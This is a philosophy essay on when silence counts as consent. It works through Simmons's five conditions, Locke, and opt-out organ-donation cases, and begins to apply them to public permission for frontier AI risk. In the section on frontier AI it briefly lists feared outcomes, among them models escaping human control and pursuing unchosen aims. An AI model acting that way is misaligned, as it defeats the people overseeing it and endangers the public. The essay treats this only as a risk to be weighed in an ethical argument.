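# When Silence Counts as Consent: The Conditions for Tacit Consent and Their Application to Frontier AI Risk

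## What does it mean to consent by staying silent?

Tacit consent is consent that a person gives by saying or doing nothing, in a setting where people understand silence as agreement. Philosophers have discussed it mainly as a possible basis for the authority of governments, since hardly anyone has expressly agreed to be governed. The idea is older than that debate and also appears in contract law, church law and ordinary committee work.

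Later writers often return to an example that A. John Simmons first used in *Tacit consent and political obligation* (1976) and gave again in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). At the end of a company's board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. Simmons holds that if everyone was awake and heard him, the members have all consented. Their consent gives Jones the right to move the meeting and obliges them to attend on Tuesday.

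James Furner (2020), in *Siyasi Yükümlülük Olmadan Zımni Rıza*, the Turkish translation of an article first published in English in 2010, thinks Simmons conflates giving the chairman the right to move a meeting with taking on a duty to attend it. Board members already have to attend mandatory meetings. Once the chairman has the right to move a meeting, they must come at the new time whether or not they agree to, so they can consent only to giving him that right. This seems correct, and it makes the example clearer. The members' silence gives the chairman permission, and their duty to attend follows from that permission together with the board's rules.

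Furner also points out that whether silence counts as consent depends heavily on the relationship between the people involved. Board members owe their chairman an answer when he puts a proposal to them through the proper channels, but a passer-by owes no answer to a street vendor who calls out an offer, so the vendor can't treat silence as agreement to buy.

### Consent, promising and approval

Simmons uses "consent" in a strict sense, to mean giving another person a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. The consenter does this by suitably expressing an intention to give this right, and takes on an obligation not to interfere. If a woman consents to a friend handling her finances, the friend may move her money in ways that would otherwise be theft. Consent creates such a right only when the act is the consenter's to permit. Ezio Di Nucci, in *Consent ain't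 anything*, remarks that he may tell pedestrians he approves of their walking past his flat, but they already had the right to walk there.

Consenting is similar to promising, and everyday speech often confuses the two. If Mr. Smiley has "consented" to speak at a dinner, he has promised to. But a promise nearly always concerns what the promiser will do, while consent in the strict sense always concerns what someone else will do. People promise in order to bind themselves, whereas they consent in order to free the other party to act. The right that a promise gives the other party, and the duty not to interfere that consent gives the consenter, are secondary.

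Consent happens at a particular time, whereas approval is an attitude. A board member can think a Tuesday meeting is a terrible idea and still consent to it by keeping quiet. Simmons holds that people's feelings about what they have consented to don't affect whether it binds them. One reason, given by Terence Rajivan Edward in *Unintentional Consent*, is that if consent required inner approval, a member who went along with a meeting to avoid opposing the majority could later get out of it by saying he had never liked the plan. Approving of something also doesn't amount to consenting to it. Di Nucci compares this to elections, where approving of a party doesn't put it in power unless people also vote for it.

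Putting up with something is also different from consenting to it. A tenant who listens to his neighbor's drumming for a year without knocking on the wall has put up with the noise, perhaps because he is polite or tired, or thinks complaining would be useless. Nobody asked him about the drumming, so his silence isn't an answer, and the neighbor has gained no right to drum.

### Actual consent and its substitutes

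In *Consent* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons distinguishes actual consent from merely hypothetical consent. Actual consent may be express, as when a friend asks to borrow a car and the owner says yes or nods. It may also be tacit, as when a train passenger asks whether anyone minds the window being open, waits a moment, hears nothing and opens it. The entry uses "tacit" a little more broadly than the book, since it includes some actions as well as silence and inactivity. In the book, Simmons uses the word only for consent that people express by remaining silent and inactive, and he holds that such consent binds exactly as a spoken yes does.

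Other things are called consent even though nobody has agreed to anything. Presumed consent, for example, is a guess that someone agrees. A woman makes this guess when she sees her neighbor's parcel getting wet on the step and takes it indoors. She is very likely right, but if he turns out to mind, he never consented.

Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to in circumstances that do not hold. Surgeons who operate on an unconscious accident victim can appeal to what the patient would have said if able to speak. Simmons regards this as a genuine justification by consent. He does not extend that to appeals to what perfectly rational people would accept, or to what real people would have accepted if pressed, because he thinks these show at most that an arrangement is good or tolerable. In a hospital, presumed and hypothetical consent usually occur together, since the staff are guessing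 what the patient would say. They are still distinct, because presumed consent concerns what the staff believe rather than what the patient would in fact say.

Under the theory of normative consent, a refusal lacks its usual force if it is wrong to refuse. Suppose a householder will not let an ambulance crew carry an injured child across his lawn, which is the only way to the road. His refusal is wrong, so on this view the crew may cross just as if he had agreed.

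### From a Latin maxim to Locke

The best-known statement about silence and agreement is the maxim *qui tacet consentire videtur*, "whoever is silent seems to consent". Hernán Corral Talciani (2011), in *Qui tacet consentire videtur*, traces it to the *Liber Sextus*, a collection of church law from the late 1290s, where it is rule 43 in a list of legal rules. Dino da Mugello, who compiled the list for Pope Boniface VIII, was an expert in Roman law, but Roman law had no such rule. The Roman jurist Paulus had said something close to the opposite, that a silent person does not confess, though it is true that he does not deny. Dino included a version of this remark too, as rule 44, although it seems to contradict rule 43.

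Dino did have some scattered Roman cases to draw on. A daughter who did not oppose the betrothal her father arranged counted as agreeing to it, and so did a father who could have opposed a loan to his son but kept quiet. In such cases the silent person knew what was happening. Medieval commentators seem to have held that silence ordinarily could not bind a person to something new, but that someone who knowingly submitted to a situation could lose the right to challenge it later. The maxim therefore grew partly out of cases that look more like putting up with something than giving permission. Corral Talciani notes that Dino's generalization now seems excessive.

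Thomas More made the most famous use of the maxim that silence gives consent at his trial for treason in 1535. One charge was that he had kept a "malicious" silence when Henry VIII's councillors asked whether he accepted the king as head of the Church in England. More replied that if the maxim was good law, his silence confirmed the statute more than it condemned it. Corral Talciani is certain that More did not mean this literally. The prosecutors dropped that charge, but the jury convicted him anyway. More's silence was far from consent, because he had stayed quiet to avoid exposing himself to the death penalty by speaking his mind.

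Furner traces tacit consent to a different part of Roman law, the "tacit declaration of will", which the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny set out in 1841. A declaration of will is a sign that someone intends to change their own legal rights or duties. It is express if the act has no other legal function, like signing a contract. It is tacit if the act already has another legal effect and observers must infer the further intention from it. For example, a creditor who accepts interest in advance tacitly promises not to call in the loan before the period it covers ends. Observers must consider all the circumstances when making this inference, and a mistake or an open protest defeats it.

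On this account, silence is not what makes consent tacit. Furner finds definitions like Simmons's trivial, because agreeing by speaking or by sitting still makes no difference to how far the agreement binds people. Simmons makes the same point himself, but his narrower definition is still useful because it isolates the cases where misreading is most likely. Silence can leave people unsure whether someone was responding at all, which a signature rarely does.

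Hobbes used a broader category in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that signs of contract are either express or "by inference", and that an inference may start from words, silence, actions or holding back from an action, so long as the sign "sufficiently argues the will of the contractor". Furner objects that this combines two different kinds of inference. When a customer points at some apples and offers a euro, the seller may have to infer which apples he means, but nobody doubts that he is making an offer. The second kind infers a further undertaking from an act that already has a settled meaning, such as inferring that a man who agrees to rent a house for a week, and so to pay for it, has also agreed to obey the country's laws.

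In a passage of the *Second Treatise of Government* that Di Nucci quotes at length, John Locke holds that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory thereby gives tacit consent to its laws. This includes the landowner, the lodger who stays a week, the person "barely travelling freely on the highway", and ultimately everyone within the borders. The traveler's case is very different from the boardroom case, because nobody has asked him anything and, on this account, his intentions don't matter.

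### Signs of consent and acts that imply it

Simmons explains what went wrong by distinguishing between giving a sign of consent and doing something that merely implies consent. An act is a sign of consent if, given the context and its conventions, it counts as expressing an intention to consent. With the right conventions, almost any act could be such a sign, including walking down a highway. But Locke claimed that using the highway always amounts to consent, with or without such a convention. Silence was a sign of consent in the boardroom because Jones had just asked for objections. Simmons sets five conditions that silence has to meet to count as consent.

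Simmons says an act can imply consent in three senses. It may show that a person was in a frame of mind to consent and would have done so if asked. It may commit him rationally to consenting. Someone who lectures at length that only an idiot would refuse to consent to being governed would look absurd if he then refused, though the lecture itself is not consent. Or it may bind him morally *as if* he had consented. A player who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though he never agreed to, perhaps because he is taking advantage of an arrangement the others keep up.

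On this reading, Locke's lodger and traveler are in the ballplayer's position. Whoever uses the roads also gets the protection of the police, the courts and the army, and it may well be wrong to accept these benefits and then reject the government's authority. If so, the obligation comes from fairness or gratitude. Simmons argues that Locke mislabeled this plausible source of obligation as consent because he was committed to the view that only a person's own consent could bind him to a government. The mislabeling undermined much of the appeal of grounding authority in consent, which was that nobody could become bound without knowing it or against his will. If people can consent just by being somewhere, they lose that protection.

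The political theorist Hanna Pitkin drew a harsher conclusion from the same passages. She argued that if consent is automatic, it can't explain why people are obliged to obey, and that in Locke's theory they are really obliged because their government is good. Simmons answers by comparing two promises to a friend, one to help him commit murder and one to give him half a year's income. Only the second promise binds, but it binds because the speaker promised. The gift's harmlessness just means that nothing prevents the promise from binding. Locke could likewise hold that people consent to both good and bad governments but that their consent obliges them only to good ones. This reply makes Locke's position consistent, but it doesn't support the claim that the traveler consented in the first place.

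Simmons finds the same confusion in much later writers, including J. P. Plamenatz, who held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of the winner. Simmons replies that an average voter may have no intention of consenting to anything. He also likes a joke of Jeremy Bentham's about a judge who had congratulated the English on being bound only by laws that had the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom. Bentham imagined the ruler of Morocco telling his people that they were just as lucky, since he was their virtual representative and made all their laws.

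### Frontier AI and the public's silence

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Some researchers and company leaders think it carries catastrophic risks, including that models could help someone make a biological weapon or cripple essential infrastructure, that models could escape human control and pursue aims nobody chose, and that a small group could use them to seize lasting power. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. But exposing people to a serious risk of death ordinarily requires their permission, and here that would include nearly everyone alive, very few of whom have expressly agreed. The companies announce their models publicly, the press reports the warnings, and most people have not objected. To claim permission for the work, a defender could argue that the public knew and nobody objected,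 just as Jones could argue about his board.

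## What must be true before silence counts as consent?

A board member who says nothing may be agreeing with the chairman, but he may also be asleep, or unsure how to object, or afraid of losing his job. Simmons drew up five conditions to exclude explanations like these. They appeared in his 1976 article and again, with small changes of wording, in the 1979 book, where he says that remarks by J. F. M. Hunter, who had written on the logic of social contracts, suggested some of them. Slightly simplified, and with labels added, they are:

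1. Awareness: it is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this, is awake and knows what is happening.
2. Period: there is a definite and reasonable length of time for objections, and the person knows the accepted way to object.
3. Cut-off: the person can tell when it has become too late to object.
4. Ease: the accepted way of objecting is reasonable, and reasonably easy to carry out.
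5. Cost: objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

The awareness condition deals with people who didn't realize they were being asked anything, such as a member who slept through Jones's question or took it for a joke. The period condition deals with a member who wants to object but doesn't know how, perhaps because he is new and thinks that objections have to go to the secretary in writing. The cut-off condition deals with a member who knows how to object and intends to, but believes he has until Friday. In all these cases, the member's silence isn't an answer to Jones's question. Simmons calls this a breakdown in communication. He thinks the original board meeting avoids it, although Jones set the time for objections only loosely.

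Simmons says that awareness, a period for objecting and a clear cut-off are usually enough, provided the general requirements for any consent are also met. He adds the conditions that objecting be easy and its consequences not too harmful because they will matter when he turns to politics. This makes sense, since objecting in an ordinary boardroom takes one word and seldom leads to anything worse than an awkward moment, whereas defenders of governments have claimed that people consented even when they could object only by leaving the country.

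Simmons tests the two additions by changing the meeting. In one version, Jones invites anyone who objects to show it by cutting off an arm at the elbow. This violates both conditions, and Simmons says the same of a rule that members can object only by resigning and giving up their company benefits. In another, board tradition requires objectors to turn a perfect back handspring. A member who manages it suffers no harm, but most can't, so their silence may only mean that they were unable to object. In a third, Jones is also the local magistrate, and objectors always end up dismissed and in prison. Raising a hand is still easy, but members' silence could now come from fear as easily as from agreement.

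Simmons holds that some reasons for keeping quiet are too weak to stop silence from counting as consent, such as a member's nervousness about speaking to Jones or worry that Jones won't give him a lift to the train station afterwards. He does not claim to know exactly how strong a reason must be. His list of conditions doesn't require that an objection would change anything, a requirement that Michael Huemer and other later writers have added.

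Simmons says the conditions need not hold if the silent person somehow confirms that they meant their silence as consent. Suppose a member didn't know when Jones would stop taking objections, but tells him afterwards that he kept quiet because Tuesday suited him. The cut-off condition guards against misunderstanding, and here there was none. This suggests that the conditions are largely rules of evidence for when other people may read silence as consent. Simmons adds that when the supposed consent is to a government's authority, people can rarely get such confirmation and even more rarely seek it.

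As worded, the exception is too broad because it covers the cost condition too. If Jones the magistrate asks a silent member whether he meant to agree, and the member risks prison by saying no, his yes is no more valid as consent than his silence was. Confirming can clarify what someone meant, but it can't make a forced choice free unless the threat has gone by the time he confirms.

### How much does the silent person have to know?

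To meet the awareness condition, a board member only has to know that Jones wants the board's agreement to a change of day. Suppose Jones also knows that pest controllers will fill the boardroom with poisonous gas early on Tuesday, and doesn't mention it. The members still meet the condition, because they know what is happening in the meeting and that their agreement is called for. If their silence doesn't give Jones permission, that is because of Simmons's more general rule that people must consent knowingly, whether they speak or stay silent.

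Simmons doesn't say in the book how much knowledge this takes. In his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that apparent consent may not bind people who have been deceived or misled, or who are ignorant of "crucial facts" through no negligence of their own. That still leaves open which facts are crucial.

Most of the work on what people must understand in order to consent comes from medicine, where patients regularly agree to things they have not understood. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) defend a minimal answer. People need to understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. Simmons's awareness and period conditions already cover most of this. For the third requirement, Millum and Bromwich ask only that both sides share an understanding of what one may now do to the other.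 A patient who lets a doctor "draw" his blood, thinking she is an artist who wants to sketch it, has not permitted her to use a needle. But a patient who knows that she will put a needle in his arm and take blood has understood enough, even if he did not understand her explanation of the risks.

Millum and Bromwich's argument relies on two versions of a story about Miguel, a cancer patient who agrees to an experimental injection. In one version, the injection carries risks that no scientist has thought of. In the other, his doctor knows about an extra risk and keeps it from him. Miguel understands the same things in both versions, yet his consent seems valid when nobody knew about the risk and invalid when the doctor hid it. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the doctor's behavior, rather than Miguel's ignorance, invalidates his consent, because she takes control of his decision by withholding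 something she has reason to think he would care about. If he had already heard about the risk somewhere else, she would still have disrespected him by hiding it, but his consent would be valid.

These verdicts seem right, but the comparison is weaker evidence for the minimal view than it looks. In the second version, the doctor tells Miguel that there may be undiscovered risks, so he knows something about them when he agrees.

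What Miguel did fits Dougherty's account in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, which holds that people can take on a risk they don't understand if they know that it exists and roughly how large it is. A patient who can't follow an explanation of an operation's side effects can still grasp that they are likely and minor, and accept them on that basis. But a novice diver who has no idea that deep water is dangerous can't accept the risk, because he doesn't know there is one.

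Dougherty agrees that people who want consent have to disclose what they know, and he derives this from a principle that covers more than consent. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and the waste injures a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site. Whether the officials can reply that he chose to walk there depends partly on whether they had publicized the danger. In general, anyone who fails in a duty to help a person choose well can't justify intruding on that person by appealing to the choice or behavior that resulted from the failure. Since the principle covers behavior as well as signatures, it extends easily to silence. Jones can't cite the board's silence about Tuesday if members would have spoken up had he mentioned the gas.

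The duty to disclose has limits. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 could not have warned him about radiation, but one who did so in 2000 could have. People are also responsible for ignorance they choose. If the officials put up a sign listing the risks and the pedestrian reads only the word "Warning" before walking on, he can't complain that nobody told him. Dougherty says much the same about people who tick a box to say they have read the terms and conditions, at least when the terms are a reasonable length.

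But Dougherty does not think disclosure is always enough, because consent can also fail when the person giving it was in too poor a position to decide, even if the other side did everything it could to help. On this view, people may have to understand something about an action's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, as well as what the action is. That seems closer to Simmons's view that innocent ignorance of crucial facts can undo consent, whether or not anyone hid them. It also seems the better view when people would be permitting a risk of death. The size of the risk is hardly background information then, because it is most of what they would be accepting.

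None of this requires expert knowledge, or even knowing exactly what will happen. Dougherty gives the example of someone who agrees to let a friend surprise them. They have permitted a range of things they would recognize as the sort of surprise they had in mind, but not a punch. For silence to permit a serious risk, it seems the silent people must know at least that the risk exists, what activity creates it, and roughly how likely and how bad it is. The people imposing the risk must also not have hidden what they knew.

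### When fear explains the silence

All consent must be voluntary as well as knowing. Simmons calls the boundary between voluntary and involuntary "a very fuzzy line", though there are obvious cases on either side. Agreement under a direct threat of serious violence, for example, is clearly involuntary. His cost condition applies the voluntariness requirement to silence, and the question is how much harm it takes to violate that condition.

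Prison and amputation suggest a very high threshold, but Simmons sets it lower when he discusses emigration. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any citizen may leave with his property, and that whoever stays has undertaken to obey. The political theorist Joseph Tussman defended a modern version, arguing that staying can be voluntary even if leaving is unpleasant. Simmons replies that a voluntary act may still not be a sign of consent. Emigrants can take their books and television sets but not their homes, families and friends. Leaving may well be a disaster for most people, "if only a small one", and he thinks this may be bad enough to violate the cost condition.

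Taken literally, the condition also rules out some consent that seems valid. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient with gangrene that she will amputate his foot in the morning unless he objects, and he says nothing because he knows the infection will otherwise kill him. Objecting would be disastrous for him, yet he seems to have consented. The condition should therefore cover only harm that comes from the act of objecting, not the loss of what the proposal would have brought. The jailed board member suffers that kind of harm, but the patient would die because he went without the amputation.

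The size of the harm may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) imagines a customer who wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling club. If he threatens to stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit, and the owner lets him in, the owner's consent is valid. If he gets in by threatening to spread false rumors that would cost the club the same $1,000, the owner's consent is invalid. The owner is under equal pressure in both cases, so the difference must be that the customer is entitled to stay away but not to slander the club.

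Dougherty therefore sets no minimum penalty. A threat to smash someone's glasses is enough to invalidate their consent, if it is the reason they agreed and they have a legitimate complaint about that penalty being attached to refusal. Someone known to smash the glasses of people who refuse him has the same effect without making a threat. The harm can also fall on others. If a terrorist will set off a bomb in a distant city unless a farmer lets the terrorist pinch him, the farmer's agreement is invalid.

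This explains the lift to the station better than the idea of extreme harm does. Jones may stop doing favors for people who annoy him, so a member who stays quiet to keep his lift has no complaint. If Jones instead let down the tires of anyone who objected, the member would suffer about the same inconvenience, but it would be hard to call his silence consent. Under Simmons's wording, it would still count as consent. So would the silence of a member who knows that Jones will jail a colleague if the member objects, because the condition covers only harm to the objector.

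On the other hand, Dougherty discusses only penalties that someone imposes, and leaves open whether social conditions can invalidate consent in the same way. The condition that objecting must not be ruinous does cover hardships that are nobody's fault, like those of emigrating. It seems best to combine the two ideas, so that silence doesn't count if the person kept it to avoid a wrongful penalty of any size, or if objecting would have been ruinous for some other reason.

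Simmons anticipates a different objection to the cost condition, that a board member who keeps quiet for fear of prison does consent but isn't bound by his consent. Simmons isn't sure whether to call coerced consent "genuine but nonbinding" or to deny that it is consent at all, and he finds that ordinary language favors neither. He chooses to deny it, to emphasize that consent involves a free choice, but says the decision hardly matters for his purposes because the coerced person has no obligation either way.

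Part of this disagreement is about words. Dougherty notes that bioethicists speak of invalid consent where criminal lawyers would say there was no consent. With silence, though, there is some reason to prefer Simmons's description. A man who says yes at gunpoint has at least said yes, and we can then ask whether his yes is valid. If he says nothing at gunpoint, he may have agreed reluctantly or given no answer, and nobody else can tell which.

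When the person seeking permission is also the one making the threat, they gain no right from the resulting silence, however we describe the case. Jailing objectors does not give Jones the right to move the meeting, and threatening to burn down the houses of villagers who complain does not give a company the right to store explosives beside their village. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) report in *Consenting under Coercion* that everyone agrees about cases like these, and that the dispute concerns threats from a third party.

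In one of Dougherty's two examples of such threats, a bully will smash someone's vase unless a bystander smashes the same person's teapot, and the owner asks the bystander to do it. This request seems to give real permission even though a threat produced it, because the bystander is doing what the owner most wants in circumstances neither can change. In the other example, the bully will smash a victim's glasses unless the victim asks a stranger for a pinch. The bully demands only the request, and the victim doesn't want the stranger to go ahead, so a stranger who knows about the threat has no permission to pinch.

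Bajaj and Tomlin think that severely coerced consent is at most partly valid, so it weakens the other person's duty without removing it. Going ahead may then be the right thing to do if there is a compelling reason, such as saving the victim's life, but it still wrongs the victim. They consider the dispute substantive because the two sides disagree about whether the victim has been wronged. In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener argues instead that the validity of the consent depends on how its recipient behaves, not on the third party's coercion by itself.

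These disputes make little difference to most attempts to get permission for a risk. Suppose the villagers' landlord, rather than the company, threatens to evict anyone who objects to the explosives. The villagers can keep their homes by staying quiet, whether or not the company then brings in the explosives, and they would much rather it didn't. The company is therefore like the stranger whom the victim asks for a pinch. On Dougherty's view, it has no permission. On the view that coerced consent can be partly valid, it would still need a compelling reason to go ahead, and saving the cost of a safer site isn't one. If the company didn't know about the threat, it might not be to blame, but it would still lack permission. The exception would be a case like the teapot, where imposing the risk itself saves the silent people from the threat, and they keep quiet because they want it to go ahead.

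## Must the silent person intend to consent?

It is easier to stay silent by accident than to say yes by accident. Someone who has forgotten to answer a question, or is still thinking about it, looks the same as someone who has decided to agree. Philosophers disagree about whether silence that isn't meant as agreement can be consent, and a case from Di Nucci illustrates the disagreement.

One Sunday evening Anna and Lena, who both live in Vienna, each read in the newspaper that Austria has just introduced an opt-out system for organ donation, under which doctors may use the organs of anyone who has not registered an objection. The article explains that readers can opt out on a government website or by sending in a coupon. Anna finds the figures on organ supply convincing and decides not to opt out. Lena is impressed by them too, but she isn't sure the system is fair and wants to read more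 about it. The next morning they both die in a car crash on the way to work. Neither had opted out, and an observer could not have told that only Anna had made up her mind.

### Consent as a state of mind

On the simplest view, consent is an attitude of willingness, and a person's words or silence are only evidence of it. Anna therefore consented and Lena didn't. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, attributes views of this kind to the legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander. On their accounts, if I privately decide that you may borrow my mug, you don't wrong me by taking it, although you are to blame if you had no good reason to think I had agreed.

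The attitude view easily explains why a bride who says "I do" under threat of violence hasn't consented. But Di Nucci argues that people often consent without an attitude of approval. Suppose a driver asks her passenger which of two roads to take, says she is happy with either, and gives him plenty of time to decide. He still can't choose when they reach the fork, so she takes one. He seems to have consented to that road even though he never came to favor it. The same can be true of customers who don't care either way about their phone company's new terms and so ignore the notice announcing them.

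A defender of the attitude view could reply that the passenger was at least willing to let the driver choose. Di Nucci answers that the passenger might have been undecided about that too. This seems right, though another of Di Nucci's examples is less convincing. He thinks a person who has been told how a site works, but carelessly posts pictures meant for a few friends, has usually consented to everyone else with access seeing them. It might be more accurate to say she can't complain about the result.

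### Intention and belief

Simmons also rejects the attitude view, but he holds that consent must be intentional. He writes that people can consent "insincerely, but not unintentionally". A man can give his brother permission to use his car while secretly planning to hide the keys. He has still consented, because he meant to give his brother the right to use the car, even though he didn't plan to let him use it.

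David Hume argued that living in a country can't be a sign of consent, because spies and outlaws live there too. Simmons replies that a spy could consent to the authority of a government he is working against, just as he could make a promise he has no intention of keeping. But Simmons holds that the spy can't consent without meaning to. His main reason is the one he gives against Locke, that if people could consent unintentionally, they would lose their protection against becoming bound unknowingly.

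On this view Lena didn't consent, because she was still deciding. Anna might have, if she meant her inaction as permission. But other people probably couldn't read even Anna's silence as consent, because the article as described gave no definite period for objecting. Simmons's exception for people who confirm what they meant would apply only if Anna had told someone why she was leaving the coupon alone.

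Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), requires beliefs rather than an intention. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, he defines consent as any behavior, including an omission, by a person who believes it will change another's "normative situation", meaning their rights and duties. The person must also believe that the change will happen because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand this.

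Raz's example is a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor who goes in just to enjoy himself isn't trying to take on an obligation, but he knows that he is taking one on, and Raz thinks that is enough for consent. A board member might stay quiet only because she wants to get home, while knowing that her silence gives the chairman the right to move the meeting. It would be odd to deny that she consented. Raz's version explains her consent more easily than Simmons's, although Simmons could say that she intended to give permission as a means of getting home.

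Lena probably fails Raz's test because she thought she was only putting off her decision. Anna passes part of it if she believed leaving the coupon alone would give doctors permission. But the law let doctors use the organs of everyone who hadn't objected, whatever they believed. If Anna understood this, she may not have thought her belief made any difference. She would then satisfy Raz's definition only if she saw her silence as giving moral as well as legal permission.

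### Consent as a public act

People often call opt-out organ donation "presumed consent", as if officials were guessing what the dead person wanted. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, thinks this is a bad way to defend opt-out systems. Consent is an action that someone either has or hasn't performed, so there is nothing to presume. But people can act by omission, and under certain background conditions, failing to register an objection is itself an act of consent. Saunders compares this to a patient whose doctor tells him that he needs an injection and should hold still. The patient implies his consent by not pulling his arm away.

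On this view, an act's public meaning determines whether it is consent. Saunders writes that people's intentions "are irrelevant to what they in fact did". Anna and Lena did the same thing, so either both consented or neither did. If the background conditions held, both did, even though Lena was undecided. A defender of the view could avoid concluding that Lena consented by requiring more than one night to respond, but then Anna wouldn't have consented either.

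Bolinger gives perhaps the best argument for not requiring an intention. Suppose Arnold wants an optional operation and asks Beth to perform it. If his consent depends on something in his mind, Beth can never be sure she has it, even if he signs a form and says he understands the risks. She might reasonably refuse to operate, since she could seriously wrong him by going ahead, and Arnold would lose an operation he wants. Consent is useful partly because it lets him relieve her of that risk. It can do so only if communicating consent is enough to give permission, at least when she has no evidence that he doesn't mean it.

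Bolinger holds that people can consent in two ways, by intending to consent or by communicating consent and not taking it back. Communication counts only if it is public knowledge in the community that the behavior communicates consent, and if people can avoid the behavior without undue burden. For example, if Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand in a way that people there understand as a bid, the auctioneer may record a bid from her unless he can see that she doesn't know the conventions.

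This is reasonable for auctions, where the community can expect newcomers to learn the rules or say that they don't know them. It is much less reasonable where the stakes are high. Millum and Bromwich imagine that Daria thinks she is proposing a kiss, while Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. They say that if he answers yes, he has not even given a token of consent. Even if Daria had spoken clearly and Ezra had misheard her, it would be hard to accept that he had agreed to the kiss.

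Bolinger largely avoids this problem by making the conditions stricter as mistakes become more serious. It is easier to consent accidentally to someone borrowing a car than to invasive surgery. The more important the right people would give up, the easier it must be for them to avoid sending the signal. The burden of avoiding it also includes everything they would have to do over a lifetime to avoid sending it whenever they don't agree.

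Silence does poorly by this standard. People are silent about nearly everything, so a rule that treated silence as permission for serious harm would require them to watch constantly for proposals and object to each one in time. That may be a fair demand on a board member during a meeting, but it would be a heavy burden on everyone for life.

Di Nucci objects to Saunders on different grounds. He argues that if consent is an action, it must be an intentional one, because otherwise people could consent by accident or under threat. A traveler may intentionally board a plane marked "London" without intentionally flying to London, Ontario. Similarly, someone may intentionally leave a coupon uncut without intentionally consenting to anything. To tell whether Anna and Lena consented, officials would have to guess what they were thinking, which is what Saunders wanted to avoid.

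Saunders could reply that the state can decide what failing to opt out means, just as it can expect people to know the law. Di Nucci answers that this reply abandons the requirement of intention instead of meeting it. He is right, but this is an objection only if consent requires an intention, which Bolinger denies.

### Access to dissent

Di Nucci proposes that consent is neither an attitude nor an action. It is simply the absence of dissent by someone who had access to dissent. He gives a formula:

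access to dissent + did not dissent = intentionally omitted to dissent = consented

He mentions three kinds of requirement for access, without claiming that they are the only ones. Some are personal, such as being able to read in the case of organ donation. Others concern institutions and the person's surroundings. The state or the health service must have made a reasonable effort to inform people, and nobody may have hidden the form. The third kind concerns time, since a reasonable period must have passed after both the change in the law and the effort to inform people. Fear and poverty can also limit access, even for someone who knows all the facts.

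This is why Di Nucci says that neither Anna nor Lena consented. If the newspapers reported the change only the day before, people did not have enough time to make an informed decision about it, whatever their opinion. He admits that this may seem counterintuitive in Anna's case, since she had made up her mind in favor, but he thinks it is a good result because it shows that, on his view, not just anything counts as consent.

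The time requirement also explains why Lena differs from the undecided passenger. He knew that he had to choose before the fork and that the driver would pick a road if he didn't, whereas Lena didn't know that her time would run out on Monday morning.

Whether Anna consented is still debatable. If she had told her husband on Sunday night that she was leaving the coupon alone so that doctors could use her organs, it would be strange to deny that she had consented just because the government's publicity campaign was too short. Access to dissent seems a better test of when other people may rely on silence alone than of whether a particular person has consented.

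The formula also fails in the other direction. Suppose Lena had lived, decided to opt out, filled in the coupon and then forgotten about it in a drawer for two years. She had every opportunity to dissent and didn't, so the formula implies that she intentionally omitted to, even though she forgot. Di Nucci acknowledges that he is stipulating what "intentionally omit" means here, but this makes it easy to miss how much he concedes. In the ordinary sense of "intentional", his view allows unintentional consent, just as Saunders's does.

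Di Nucci could answer that silence shows both what someone prefers and how strongly. If Lena never got round to sending in the coupon, perhaps she didn't mind very much. That may often be true when objecting is easy and the stakes are low. But indifference is a poor explanation for the silence of people who forget, are ill or are overwhelmed by more urgent problems.

### The daydreaming board member

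Edward explicitly defends the view that a person can consent without intending to. In his version of the boardroom example, one member starts daydreaming well before the end of the meeting and doesn't hear Jones clearly announce the new time and ask for objections. Edward thinks it would be perfectly ordinary for colleagues to tell the member later that he consented because he didn't object, and that he now has to attend.

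Simmons calls unintentional consent absurd, and Edward considers two possible reasons for this. One is that "consent" simply means something intentional. But the daydreamer's colleagues don't seem to be misusing the word when they say he consented, so this claim about its meaning needs an argument. The other is that people need protection from others who would claim rights over them. Edward agrees, but says we can protect them by requiring instead that they be responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer meets this requirement because he could have paid attention and didn't.

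Edward adds that people can intentionally agree to a system in which they may later consent unintentionally. Someone might join the board under a contract in which members who don't object to a clear proposal count as consenting to it, whatever they intend. If they can give up other rights by agreement, it is hard to see why they couldn't agree to this.

The example is persuasive, but it depends heavily on its board setting. The daydreamer chose to join, he has a duty to listen, and he stands to lose only a free Tuesday morning. If Furner is right about mandatory meetings, the daydreamer's colleagues could be right about his duty even if he didn't consent. People who never joined anything and had no duty to listen can't become bound in this way.

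Edward himself suggests that unintentional consent might create some obligations but not political ones, in reply to Simmons's worry that people could become bound to a government without knowing it. Not all consent is binding, as when a child consents to hard labor. A defender of unintentional consent can therefore accept it for meetings and reject it for anything as serious as being governed.

This makes the disagreement with Simmons much smaller in serious cases. Edward's daydreamer and Bolinger's bidder show that people can sometimes lose small things through inattention, but neither example gives much reason to think that people could permit a grave risk to their lives that way.

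### Does silence show what people want?

In *Tacitly opting out of organ donation* (2012), De Wispelaere accepts that consent can be tacit but thinks Saunders goes too far in making intentions irrelevant. He argues that acts of consent should normally be "minimally approval-tracking", meaning that the probability that a person who performs the act wants what they are consenting to must reach some threshold, such as more than 50%. He also suggests comparing consent procedures by how well they track what people want. In *Opt-out donation and tacit consent* (2012), Saunders replies that it isn't obvious that consent has to track approval, and that opt-out systems can track it anyway.

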